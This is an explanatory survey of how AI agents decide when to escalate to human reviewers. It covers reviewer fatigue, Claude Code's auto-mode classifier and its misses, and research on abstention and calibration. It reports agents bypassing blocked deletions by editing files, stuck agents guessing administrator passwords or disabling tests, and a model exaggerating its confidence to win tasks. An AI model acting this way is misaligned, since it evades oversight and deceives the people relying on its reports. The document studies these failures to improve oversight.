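Here T is the number of rounds the system will run, with at most one case in each, and the logarithm is natural. If T is 100,000, ten correct answers in a row give an estimate of only 0.25. With no delay, the agent would need 691 correct answers in a row to pass the disk's threshold of 0.98, which would cost $13,820 of the engineer's time. A mistake would increase the number of answers needed. Needing so many answers may be reasonable for a deletion that agents propose every few minutes, but it is far too slow for one that comes up twice a month.

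The system compares the pessimistic estimate with a threshold that falls as the backlog grows, as in the earlier queueing models, so it collects fewer reviews when people are busy. Saketos and colleagues measure the system's extra loss compared with one that knew the accuracies from the start. If every accuracy is clearly above or below the thresholds, this extra loss grows only with the logarithm of T. In the worst case it grows roughly with the square root of T, and they prove that no other method can do much better in general.

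The tests of the method used two sets of mathematics problems and one of medical questions, with small Qwen models. Each model answered every question 20 times, and the share of answers that agreed served as its confidence. On the mathematics problems, this share was a fairly good guide to accuracy, so a rule that used it without adjusting it did about as well as the learning method over 100,000 questions. On the medical questions, the share was nearly useless. Even when all 20 answers agreed, the larger model was right only 79 percent of the time and the smaller one 68 percent. The rule's extra loss on these questions was 20 to 65 times that of a less cautious version of the learning method. That version had the lowest extra loss in all six tests.

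The reviewers in these tests were simulated and always gave the correct answer, however many questions were waiting. When a real engineer approves a harmful deletion, the deletion goes ahead and the system also records her approval as evidence that the agent was right. If she approves most requests without reading them, the estimate of p rises with every review, and the agent soon stops asking about the cases where it most needs her review.

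## How well supervisors judge as requests multiply

The running example assumes that the engineer is right 99 percent of the time about the filling disk, whether it is her first request of the day or her hundredth. To see how much depends on that figure, suppose she approves every safe deletion and catches a share q of the harmful ones. Her accuracy is then:

h = p + (1 − p)q

The agent is wrong 5 percent of the time, so an accuracy of 0.99 means she catches 80 percent of its harmful deletions. Her review prevents $80 of the agent's $100 expected loss and costs $20 of her time. If she caught only 20 percent, the review would prevent only as much loss as it costs. Below 20 percent, the agent should delete the files without asking, even if she could answer at once.

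### Anthropic's test of permission prompts

Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, has measured this share for users of its coding agent, Claude Code. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user for permission before most actions that change files or run commands. In auto mode, a second language model, the classifier, checks the riskier actions instead. Anthropic published its results in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default on several plans. It was testing its own product, so it had an interest in the outcome.

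Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, whom a research vendor recruited for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

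The testers blocked 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6 percent), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent). Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of them caught, which is enough to calculate the rest of the table.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

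The testers caught 15 percent of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5 percent of those it missed. A second check by a person would therefore have raised the total number of commands caught from 937 to 943.

People also did worse as sessions went on. They blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when each tester saw the dangerous command. If it didn't, the testers who had already seen 50 prompts may have been those who approved quickly from the start.

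If the engineer did no better than these testers, reviewing the disk deletion would prevent $17 of losses early in the day and $5 later on. Both are less than the $20 her time costs, so the agent shouldn't ask. But she has more reason to read the request than the testers did, because a mistake would damage her own company's backup. The experiment also measured only missed dangers, so a reviewer who refused every command would have scored 100 percent.

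In everyday use, people approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove users are careless. They reject 39 percent of the plans Claude proposes, which suggests they read some requests more closely than others, though they may also reject a harmless plan because they want something different. Users can also avoid the prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the permission checks. An agent that asks too often may therefore end up with no human review at all.

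Anthropic also compared real manual and auto-mode sessions from May and June 2026. All of them had been flagged by its safety systems and came from users who had agreed to share their data. A language model graded how much harm each session did and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, on the level of deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3 percent of the manual sessions and 2.4 percent of the auto-mode sessions.

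This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the product's documentation, recommends manual mode for sensitive work. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving company, who uses auto mode for all his coding but switches back when his work affects other teams. There may therefore have been more to damage in manual sessions. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often either mode leads to harm overall.

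### How auto mode decides

Auto mode lets many actions through without consulting the classifier, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). It allows tools that can't change anything, such as file searches, and actions that the user's settings permit, unless those settings are so broad that they would let the agent run any code. It also allows edits to files inside the project folder, since users can review those later through version control. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the classifier.

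The classifier first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it blocks the action, it checks again with step-by-step reasoning, which clears most of the false alarms. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might mislead it. It also doesn't see the agent's search results, because an attacker could hide instructions in them. But this means the classifier couldn't check the agent's evidence that nothing reads the old log files.

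When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to do the job. It can also ask the user for permission. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve each action, or stops if no user is present. Every block counts equally toward these limits, whether the agent tried to delete a production database or change a shared test file. The classifier should never approve certain actions, such as sending company secrets to an outside service. A user who wants one of these has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

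In the March tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic employees' sessions. The quick check alone would have blocked 8.5 percent. Anthropic also tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The quick check missed 6.6 percent of these and the full process missed 17 percent, because the second look cleared some dangerous actions along with the safe ones. With so few cases, the full process's true miss rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 percent.

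In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had approved. A user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change, for example, hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic accepts that auto mode may be a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. It still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems, which would include the server with the filling disk.

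*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent test, found far more misses. It used 128 requests in which the user's goal was clear but the limits of the task were not. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81 percent of those it should have blocked. More than a third of the 253 actions were file edits inside the project, which never reached the classifier. Among the 160 that reached it, the classifier missed 70 percent of the dangerous actions and blocked 32 percent of the safe ones.

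Auto mode did worst on clean-up tasks, where it missed 93 percent. When the usual command for deleting something wasn't available, agents got the same result by editing files. Edits in the working folder still skipped the classifier in the later version of Claude Code that *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested.

Ji and colleagues don't think their result contradicts Anthropic's, because they deliberately chose ambiguous tasks. Anthropic has also strengthened the classifier since then. But the two results suggest that the 89 percent figure holds only for commands that are clearly dangerous. For example, deleting old log files doesn't look dangerous unless one knows that the backup server needs them. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that constant prompts don't keep people safe. He points out that auto mode still missed 11 percent of the dangerous commands,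 and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

### A simulated reviewer who tires

If people catch fewer mistakes as they review more requests, asking about everything can let more harm through than asking less often. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates this with a reviewer who is perfectly reliable up to a certain number of reviews, then gets steadily worse:

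reliability at review n = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − capacity))

A supervisor with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action in her first 25 reviews. Her reliability then falls by 0.02 with each review, to 0.90 at the thirtieth and 0.2 at the sixty-fifth, where it stays.

Turan applied the formula to 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, most of them hard to judge. He labelled 83 as dangerous, meaning they needed approval or should never run. Fixed rules gave the clear cases a risk score, and a language model scored the rest. Actions that scored above a threshold went to the simulated reviewer. The table compares the threshold that let the fewest dangerous actions through with sending the reviewer every action.

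| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to hand over | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if she reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, about 35 of the 83 dangerous actions got through when the system handed over 64 percent of all actions, and about 47 got through when it handed over every action. Both numbers are high partly because the risk scores did a poor job of identifying dangerous actions. To hand over every dangerous action, the system would have had to hand over nearly every safe one too.

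The result follows from the fatigue curve, which Turan assumed rather than measured and which includes no recovery after a break. He describes the work as a model that should lead to a study of real people. The order of the actions also matters. If the dangerous ones had been evenly spaced, the modeled reviewer would have let through about 51 percent of them at full review instead of 57, so more of them probably came late in the list, when the reviewer was already tired.

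It is also uncertain which actions were dangerous. Turan had a language model label the same 125 actions in three roles, as a cautious, a pragmatic and a compliance-minded reviewer. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, while the cautious one called 45 safe. Agreement among the three was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. A reasonable reviewer might therefore have deliberately approved some of the actions that count as misses in the simulation.

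The model is still useful for showing how one request can affect later ones. While the engineer's reliability is falling, each review makes her two percentage points less likely to catch a mistake in every review that follows. For cases like the filling disk, that costs $2 per later review. A request with ten others behind it therefore does $20 of harm through fatigue, as much as the cost of her time, in addition to the harm of making the others wait.

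The harm is greater if an important request comes late. Suppose the engineer has already reviewed 40 routine requests when the firewall change arrives, and the agent's expected loss on that change is $200. With a capacity of 25, her reliability has fallen to 0.68, so her review prevents $136 of the loss instead of all of it. If fatigue is the problem, the company should send her fewer routine requests, put the most valuable ones first, and let her rest or pass the work to a colleague before her accuracy drops. Someone could also exploit fatigue by deliberately overloading a reviewer.

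Fatigue could explain why the share of dangerous commands the testers rejected fell from 17 to 5 percent over a session. But it doesn't explain most of the mistakes Anthropic observed, because the testers were already approving 83 percent of the dangerous commands near the start. Shorter shifts would not have prevented those early mistakes.

### Trust in a reliable agent

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a machine proposes instead of looking for evidence against it. It can affect even a rested reviewer with plenty of time. If the last 200 proposals were fine, she may reasonably expect the next one to be fine too, and only glance at it. Passi and Singh argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that, for this reason, highly reliable agents can be harder to supervise than unreliable ones.

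An older experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua seems to support them. He had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 job applications. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes the management scholar Ethan Mollick, who reports that recruiters with a high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with a low-quality AI or none.

However, people who make less effort don't always trust the AI too much. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people made less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction but still gave AI predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident about their own evidence. Warning such people not to trust the AI could make their decisions worse.

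In that study, the best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction. Nearly all the benefit came from dividing the cases, and showing people the predictions added very little.

The same remedy could help the engineer. If the agents ask her about all hundred disk repairs, she sees 19 safe deletions for every harmful one. If they use a good estimate of p to send her only ten doubtful cases, including all five mistakes, half of the requests she sees are for harmful deletions, so she has a reason to investigate each one. But she would no longer see mistakes that the agents make with high confidence.

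### Hurrying because others are waiting

A reviewer may also check less because she has correctly judged that checking more would do harm. Bartolucci and Vivo, whose queueing model also covers the repair of missed mistakes, calculate how an ideal reviewer would divide her time. She first estimates the risk that an AI's draft contains a mistake, and examines it only if that risk is above:

θ / (κK)

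Here θ is the harm from delaying everyone else while she works, κ is how quickly checking reduces the risk, and K is the loss from a mistake she misses. When the queue gets longer, θ rises, so she lets riskier drafts through and spends less time on the ones she checks.

In the paper's example, κ and K are both 2. With a normal mix of drafts, θ is 0.426 and the supervisor checks any draft with more than a 10.6 percent chance of a mistake. When risky drafts become more common, they take up more of her time and the queue grows, which raises θ to 1.316 and the threshold for checking to 32.9 percent. A draft with a 30 percent chance of a mistake that used to get about half an hour of checking now gets none.

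Telling this reviewer to be more careful would only make the other requests wait longer. If congestion is the cause, the company has to reduce the number of requests or add reviewers. It should also show her how much harm each mistake would do, because a reviewer who sees only the queue may hurry too much.

One way to distinguish haste from fatigue is to see when accuracy recovers. If the engineer is hurrying because of the queue, she should start checking properly again as soon as it clears, but if she is tired, she will keep missing mistakes until she has rested. Congestion is unlikely to explain Anthropic's result, because each tester was handling one agent's prompts rather than a shared queue, though testers may still have rushed because they wanted to get on with the coding task.

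### Paying for vigilance

Checking requests carefully takes effort, and a reviewer may gain nothing from it. If an agent is nearly always right, a reviewer who approves every request without reading it will have almost the same record as one who reads them all.

Suppose the engineer would need an extra $5 to review a deletion carefully instead of glancing at it, and that a careful review catches 80 percent of harmful deletions while a glance catches none. When the agent is wrong 5 percent of the time, careful review improves the result in 4 cases out of 100. If the company pays her a bonus for each correct result, the bonus has to be at least $125 for her to choose the careful review. If the agent improves and is wrong only 0.5 percent of the time, the bonus has to be at least $1,250. The company would pay this for nearly every deletion, to reduce an expected loss of $10.

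Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that, to keep people making an effort, any payment that depends only on the accuracy of the final results must grow without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. This applies to simple bonuses and to payments based on random checks or on agreement with other reviewers. More complicated schemes of this kind may need payments to grow more slowly than a simple bonus, but still without limit.

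Yin and colleagues propose a bonus for catching mistakes that the company has planted, since the number of planted mistakes doesn't depend on how good the AI is. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, summarizes earlier research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon that suggests another remedy, which is to use an AI that is predictably strong on some tasks and weak on others. It is cheaper to supervise than one that fails rarely and at random, because people know where to look. The magazine adds that a company might even choose a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged.

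These models assume that reviewers care only about pay and effort. An on-call engineer probably also cares whether the database works, so her effort wouldn't fall to zero. But giving an AI more authority can weaken that motive too. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn’t Necessarily the Best AI* gives the example of drivers who stop checking their mirrors. Poor incentives may explain much of Anthropic's result, since a dangerous command couldn't damage anything the testers owned.

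### Taking over without the context

Even an attentive reviewer can't judge a request if she doesn't know what the agent has been doing. Passi and Singh argue that people can intervene effectively only if they understand the agent's limits, can observe its work and can control it. They think developers favour confirmation prompts partly because prompts are easier to build than a usable account of the agent's work.

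A complete record isn't necessarily usable. Passi and Singh cite a study in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, had to find the two American presidents' birthplaces that are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. The engineer's five-minute review costs $20, so half an hour costs $120, more than the $100 the company expects to lose if the agent deletes the log files without asking.

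Checking only the result isn't enough either. In a biology laboratory where Passi and Singh did their fieldwork, researchers asked an agent to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent used one fly to represent the whole group, but its averages were still within the accepted range because that fly happened to move at close to the average speed. The researchers discovered this only when they examined how the agent had reached its answer.

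For another task, the lead researcher relied on a simple graph of a fly's left and right front legs. The legs of a walking fly move alternately, so if the two lines on the graph don't alternate, something has gone wrong. Checking the graph took much less effort than reading a log, but it could miss some mistakes, such as an error that shifted all the labels by one video frame. These cases come from one laboratory and don't show how common such problems are, but they suggest what a good request should contain.

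The agent with the full disk could send the engineer the server's own record of which programs opened the log files and the exact command it would run, and tell her whether she could undo it. An explanation written by the agent would be less useful, because such explanations can be convincing but wrong, as Passi and Singh warn.

A supervisor needs even more context to take over a job than to approve one step. After auto mode blocks three actions in a row, it brings in a user who may not have been watching. The engineer at Nuro usually runs three or four sessions at once and looks in when he needs to. Before taking one over, he has to find out what the agent has changed, what it was trying to do and why the classifier stopped it. A takeover therefore requires more attention than a simple approval, and the meta-controller should use a different c for each. The agent can reduce the attention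 needed by leaving the system in a safe state and keeping a short record of its changes as it works.

A supervisor may also lack the skill to take over. If agents do all the routine disk repairs, the engineer gets less practice and may slowly forget how the backup system works. Mollick mentions a loss of skill as well as carelessness among the recruiters, though 44 applications are too few to show what happens over several years. A clearer request won't help an engineer who no longer understands the system. She needs to keep doing some repairs herself, including ones the agents could do more cheaply.

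## How language-model agents escalate and how they can be trained to

The engineer can't stop a mistake that no agent brings to her, however carefully she reads the requests she receives. Many agents have no separate meta-controller, so the language model itself determines when to ask. Training leaves each model with some tendency to ask or go ahead, and this tendency works like a threshold that nobody chose.

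### Thresholds that nobody chose

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured this tendency in eight models, two each from the Qwen3.5, GPT-5, Llama and Mistral families. The models predicted people's real decisions: whether a hotel guest kept a booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether crowdworkers labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher.

Every test had two turns. In the first, the model read the case and a hint about how predictable such cases were, for example that lenders had approved 91 percent of applicants with a credit score above 700. It then made a prediction and explained it in one sentence. In the second turn, it chose whether to implement its prediction or escalate to a human. The basic prompt didn't specify how bad a mistake or an escalation would be.

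The researchers varied the hint to measure how often each model escalated at each level of accuracy. They fitted a straight line to each model's results to find the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time, which they call its implicit threshold. The thresholds ranged from 53 percent for GPT-5-mini to above 100 percent for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A threshold above 100 percent means that, according to the fitted line, the model would usually escalate even if the hint made the answer certain. Model size didn't explain the differences. The larger Qwen3.5 model had a higher threshold than the smaller one (81 versus 56 percent), but GPT-5-mini had a much lower threshold than the smaller GPT-5-nano (53 versus 91 percent).

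An agent with GPT-5-mini's threshold would delete the log files on the filling disk when it is 95% accurate, which would cost an average of $60 more than handing over the decision. An agent with Llama 3.3's threshold would correctly ask about the disk, but it would also ask about a routine deletion that it gets right 999 times in 1,000. The models didn't know the costs, so neither threshold is wrong in itself. GPT-5-mini's threshold would be nearly perfect if a mistake cost only twice as much as a request.

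The researchers estimated how accurate each model believed itself to be by removing the hint and measuring how often it escalated. If a model escalated as often without a hint as it did when the hint pointed to 85 percent accuracy, they inferred that it believed it was right 85 percent of the time. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case (66 percent). The accuracy they believed they had ranged from 76 to 97 percent on average, while their actual accuracy averaged between 75 and 80 percent.

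GPT-5-mini's average estimate of its own accuracy, 80 percent, was close to the actual 78 percent only because large errors cancelled out. It underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 percentage points on loans and overestimated it by up to 27 points on Wikipedia comments. A company that checked only the average would miss these errors.

These beliefs are estimated indirectly, on the assumption that a model escalates for the same reasons with and without a hint. Some models' escalation rates went up and down as the hinted accuracy rose. Where the rate hardly changes with accuracy, a small difference in the rate makes a large difference to the inferred belief.

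### Stating the costs and teaching the calculation

The researchers then told two of the models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating, which makes 0.75 the right threshold. They also let the models reason for longer before answering. The table shows the share of cases in which each model chose correctly between implementing and escalating.

| Change to the test | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
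|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Stated costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

For Qwen3.5-9B, neither stating the costs nor allowing more reasoning did much by itself. With more reasoning, the model predicted better but escalated less, so it went ahead too often. With both changes, the stated costs gave it a reason to escalate, and the extra reasoning let it work out when. GPT-5-mini could use the stated costs even with little reasoning, perhaps because OpenAI doesn't let users turn its reasoning off completely.

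These scores count all wrong choices equally, so they don't show how much money the remaining mistakes would cost. Implementing at an accuracy of 0.74 costs only 4 percent more than escalating, while implementing at 0.55 costs 80 percent more.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also fine-tuned (further trained) Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of the calculation. If the hint gives an accuracy of 91 percent and a mistake is four times as bad as a request, the example multiplies the 9 percent error rate by four. The result, 0.36, is below 1, so the model should implement its prediction. After this training, the model made the right choice in at least 98 percent of cases for every dataset and every wording of this trade-off, including on the film ratings, which they had left out of the training.

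Without the hint, the score fell to about 84 percent, averaged over cost ratios from 2 to 50. The average hides how poorly the model estimated its own accuracy. It made up a figure, usually between 75 and 85 percent, and then did the arithmetic correctly. At a cost ratio of 50 the threshold is 0.98, so any figure in that range leads the model to escalate, which is usually right. At a ratio of 2 the threshold is 0.5, so any such figure leads it to go ahead. The made-up figure matters at a ratio of 4, where the model chose correctly only 48 to 68 percent of the time.

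The training therefore taught the model how to use a value of p but not how to find one. A meta-controller that already has the value can make the same comparison in one line of code, without training.

### When Claude Code stops to ask

Tests like these can't show how often agents ask in ordinary work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 500,000 interactive sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users also interrupted it more on complex tasks, but its questions increased faster. According to Cosmic JS, a software company that summarized the study, the agent asked for clarification in 16.4 percent of turns on the most complex tasks, while users interrupted in 7.1 percent. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, and the median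 turn is about 45 seconds.

The agent most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35 percent of stops). It also stopped to collect diagnostic information or test results (21 percent), clarify a vague request (13 percent), get a missing password or other access (12 percent), and get approval before acting (11 percent). So it handed the user a decision in about 46 percent of stops and asked for information or access in another 46 percent.

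The agent asked more questions on harder tasks, which is encouraging, but the study doesn't show that it asked at the right moments. Anthropic accepts that some questions may have been unnecessary and that features such as Plan Mode may have affected the results. Claude itself classified the sessions, and the study can't count the questions Claude should have asked but didn't. In about 32 percent of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and the agent could probably have avoided some of these interruptions by asking first.

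Whether the agent stops by itself matters more as users gain experience. New users let Claude Code act without their approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in, which works only if they notice the problem or the agent tells them.

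### Missing the gap, or seeing it and carrying on

Agents may fail to ask because they don't notice that anything is missing. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 300 programming and database tasks. Each had three to five gaps, where a fact was missing, ambiguous or contradicted by another. One task asked for the number of "quick pit stops" without giving a time limit for a quick one. The agent could ask a simulated human, who answered if the question was specific enough.

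Four leading models of early 2026 solved 86 to 91 percent of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts when they were given all the facts, and 5 to 39 percent when they had to ask for them. On the programming tasks, they solved 67 to 85 percent when given all the facts and 1 to 9 percent when they had to ask.

These drops make the agents look worse at asking than they were, because one unresolved gap was enough to fail a task. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61 percent of the gaps in the database tasks. If an agent has a 61 percent chance of resolving each of four gaps, independently, it resolves all four in 14 percent of attempts. Its chance of doing so at least once in three attempts is 36 percent, close to the 39 percent of tasks the model solved.

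The models also failed in different ways. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex asked few questions and acted confidently on wrong assumptions. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked more than six questions per database task, but only 36 percent of them were about a real gap. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that a task was impossible and then submitted an answer anyway. GPT-5.5, a later model, did best of the ten tested, but it resolved only about half of the gaps and solved 29 percent of the tasks.

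Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, studied agents that had clearly got stuck. They took 102 software repairs that an agent could normally complete and introduced faults into the computer it was working on. In some cases, they made the source code folder read-only, so that only an administrator could restore access. For each kind of fault, they defined in advance what an agent had to see and try before it had enough evidence that it needed help.

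Across eight models, agents collected enough evidence to stop in nearly 99 percent of the runs that required outside help, after seven or eight steps on average. They then made about 39 more attempts to use their tools, and 34 percent of runs reached the 80-step limit. In about 4 percent of runs, the agent tried something unsafe, such as guessing an administrator's password or disabling a test it was supposed to pass. Every unsafe attempt that the researchers detected came after the agent had collected that evidence.

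The researchers then gave the agents a tool for escalating to a human, with instructions on when to use it. The share of runs that reached the limit fell to 6.7 percent, and the share with unsafe attempts fell below 1 percent. Even without the tool, the agents could end a run and report that they hadn't verified their work, so they hadn't carried on simply because they couldn't stop. The researchers introduced the tool and the instructions together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Escalation had a small drawback, since in ten runs the agent gave up on a temporary fault that would have cleared after two failed calls.

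### How rewards encourage guessing or asking

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models guess partly because training and tests reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. If a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

The same thing could happen with the server agents. If the company judges them only by how few questions they ask, they will learn to delete files without asking. If it penalizes them for their own mistakes but not for questions, they will learn to ask about every deletion, because the engineer is then responsible for the outcome. To learn the threshold of 0.98, an agent has to lose $20 for each request and $2,000 for each wrong deletion, including any the engineer approved.

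Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained models with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. Answering is then worth p − λ(1 − p), so the model should answer only when:

p > λ/(1 + λ)

Researchers trained copies of a small Qwen model on logic puzzles, using different penalties (λ) for wrong answers. With no penalty, the model almost always answered and was wrong about 15 percent of the time. With λ = 1, it was wrong less than 2 percent of the time and declined about 60 percent of the hard puzzles but only 10 percent of the easy ones. With λ = 20, it declined every puzzle.

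With λ = 1, a somewhat larger model's wrong answers on harder mathematics fell from 11.4 to about 6 percent, and its right answers fell by only about one percentage point. With λ = 10, its wrong answers fell below 3 percent, but it declined a third of the problems. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, especially in larger models.

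The disk's threshold of 0.98 corresponds to a penalty of λ = 49. The puzzle model had already stopped answering at λ = 20, so a small model trained with the disk's penalty might ask about everything.

Telling a model the penalty for a wrong answer is much easier than retraining it, but Mohamadi and colleagues found that telling it hardly worked. They warned 11 leading models of 2025 that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically declined fewer than 1 percent of questions and got more than 10 percent wrong. Stating the penalties did help GPT-5-mini in the escalation tests, possibly because those tests also supplied an accuracy figure and made escalation a separate choice.

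A model trained with one penalty also can't adjust its threshold when the engineer's queue grows. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a single model to read the penalty from its prompt, and it responded in the right direction but only weakly. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) takes a similar approach for clarifying questions. The assistant gets the current penalties in its prompt and reasons about the reward for each action before choosing one.

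### Training agents to ask useful questions

A model may need training to benefit from the chance to ask questions. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025), an untrained model did no better when it could interact with the user, because it interacted poorly. Training improved its results, but models trained only to complete tasks gradually became less proactive, so the researchers also had to reward how the models interacted.

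Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, an open model, on 120 of their tasks. It earned 0.3 points for each question about a real gap and lost 0.1 for each useless or repeated one. It also received a final reward equal to the share of the gaps it had asked about. The trained model asked better questions and solved more tasks. A model trained only on database tasks also asked better questions about programming, and vice versa. This suggests that part of the skill is general, though each test used only 30 tasks.

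The size of the rewards determines how readily the model asks. In a task with four gaps, a useful question earns 0.3 points plus another 0.25 at the end, while a useless one loses 0.1. Asking therefore raises the expected reward whenever the question has more than about a 15 percent chance of being useful. That threshold may suit a programmer working with one agent, but it would quickly overload an engineer who answers questions from many.

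Other experiments use different training signals. *SpeakRL* (2025) uses a second language model to score the quality of each question, and reports a success rate 80 percent higher than the untrained model's. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) combines a reward for the final answer with a reward for the information gained from each question. *PACT* (2026), on robots that assist people, uses a learning-to-defer loss that penalizes the model for each question and for errors it could have avoided by asking. The loss doesn't count human mistakes, so in the filling-disk example the model would learn a threshold of 0.99 instead of 0.98.

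Several of these methods train the agent with a simulated human who knows the right answer, never tires and answers immediately. An agent trained this way may ask too often when its real supervisor is busy or knows no more than it does.

### Reasons to misreport confidence

An agent that can estimate p accurately may still have a reason to misreport it. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models an agent that earns a fee whenever a user gives it a task, whether or not it succeeds. Before each task, the agent learns whether its chance of success is high or low and reports one or the other to the user. The user then delegates the task or does it herself, in which case she doesn't find out whether the agent would have succeeded.

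For a game with two rounds, the researchers prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium (a situation in which neither side can gain by changing its behaviour). If the user expected honest reports, she would blame a failure after a confident report on bad luck, so the agent could exaggerate without losing her trust. However, an agent that values the next fee and has a fragile reputation does best by exaggerating only some of the time.

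The researchers then put a language model in the agent's place and told it how likely it actually was to succeed. It reported high confidence on 56 percent of the tasks it would probably fail. Since the model had been given the right figure, poor self-knowledge can't explain this. But the experiment gave the model a fee to earn, so it doesn't show that ordinary training produces the same motive. Arghal and colleagues argue that training on human approval could produce it without anyone intending it to.

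The model also answered real mathematics questions and had to estimate its own accuracy. Its average confidence was about 10 percentage points above its accuracy outside the game, and the gap rose to 19 points in the game. Its confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right, as the average difference in confidence between right and wrong answers fell from 0.285 to 0.139.

A company could use past success rates to correct the exaggerated scores, but this wouldn't restore the lost difference between the scores of good and bad answers. The researchers estimate that the exaggeration would make a trusting user lose 68 percent of what she could gain from an honest agent. About 71 percent of that loss would remain even if she knew exactly how the agent exaggerated.

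Rewarding accurate forecasts doesn't fully solve the problem if the agent also gains by acting. Suppose the server agent's penalty is the squared error of its forecast, as in the Brier score. If its true accuracy is 0.95, reporting 0.98 raises the expected penalty by only 0.03², or 0.0009. A larger reward on the same scale for completing the repair would give the agent a reason to exaggerate just enough to avoid a review. A company should therefore not reward an agent for acting without approval and then rely on its stated confidence to decide when it needs approval.

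### A gate outside the agent, or the agent's own judgement

These incentives are a strong reason to put the meta-controller outside the agent, as a gate that the agent's actions have to pass, like Claude Code's auto mode. The gate can use the company's costs and the current length of the queue, and its rule stays the same when the company changes models. It can also estimate p from test results and past outcomes, which are harder for the agent to distort than its own stated confidence.

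Chen and colleagues tested a mild form of outside control on Qwen3-Coder-30B, which had used the escalation tool in only about 20 percent of the runs where it needed help. A rule-based monitor detected combinations of events that suggested the agent was blocked, such as a refused edit, a file owned by the administrator and a failed attempt to change its permissions. The monitor then prompted the agent to review its remaining options but left the decision to the agent. On 102 new tasks, the share of blocked runs in which the agent escalated rose from 16 to 43 percent. When the agent escalated, a script fixed the fault, and the share of successful repairs rose from 8 to 22 percent. Results on tasks without faults hardly changed.

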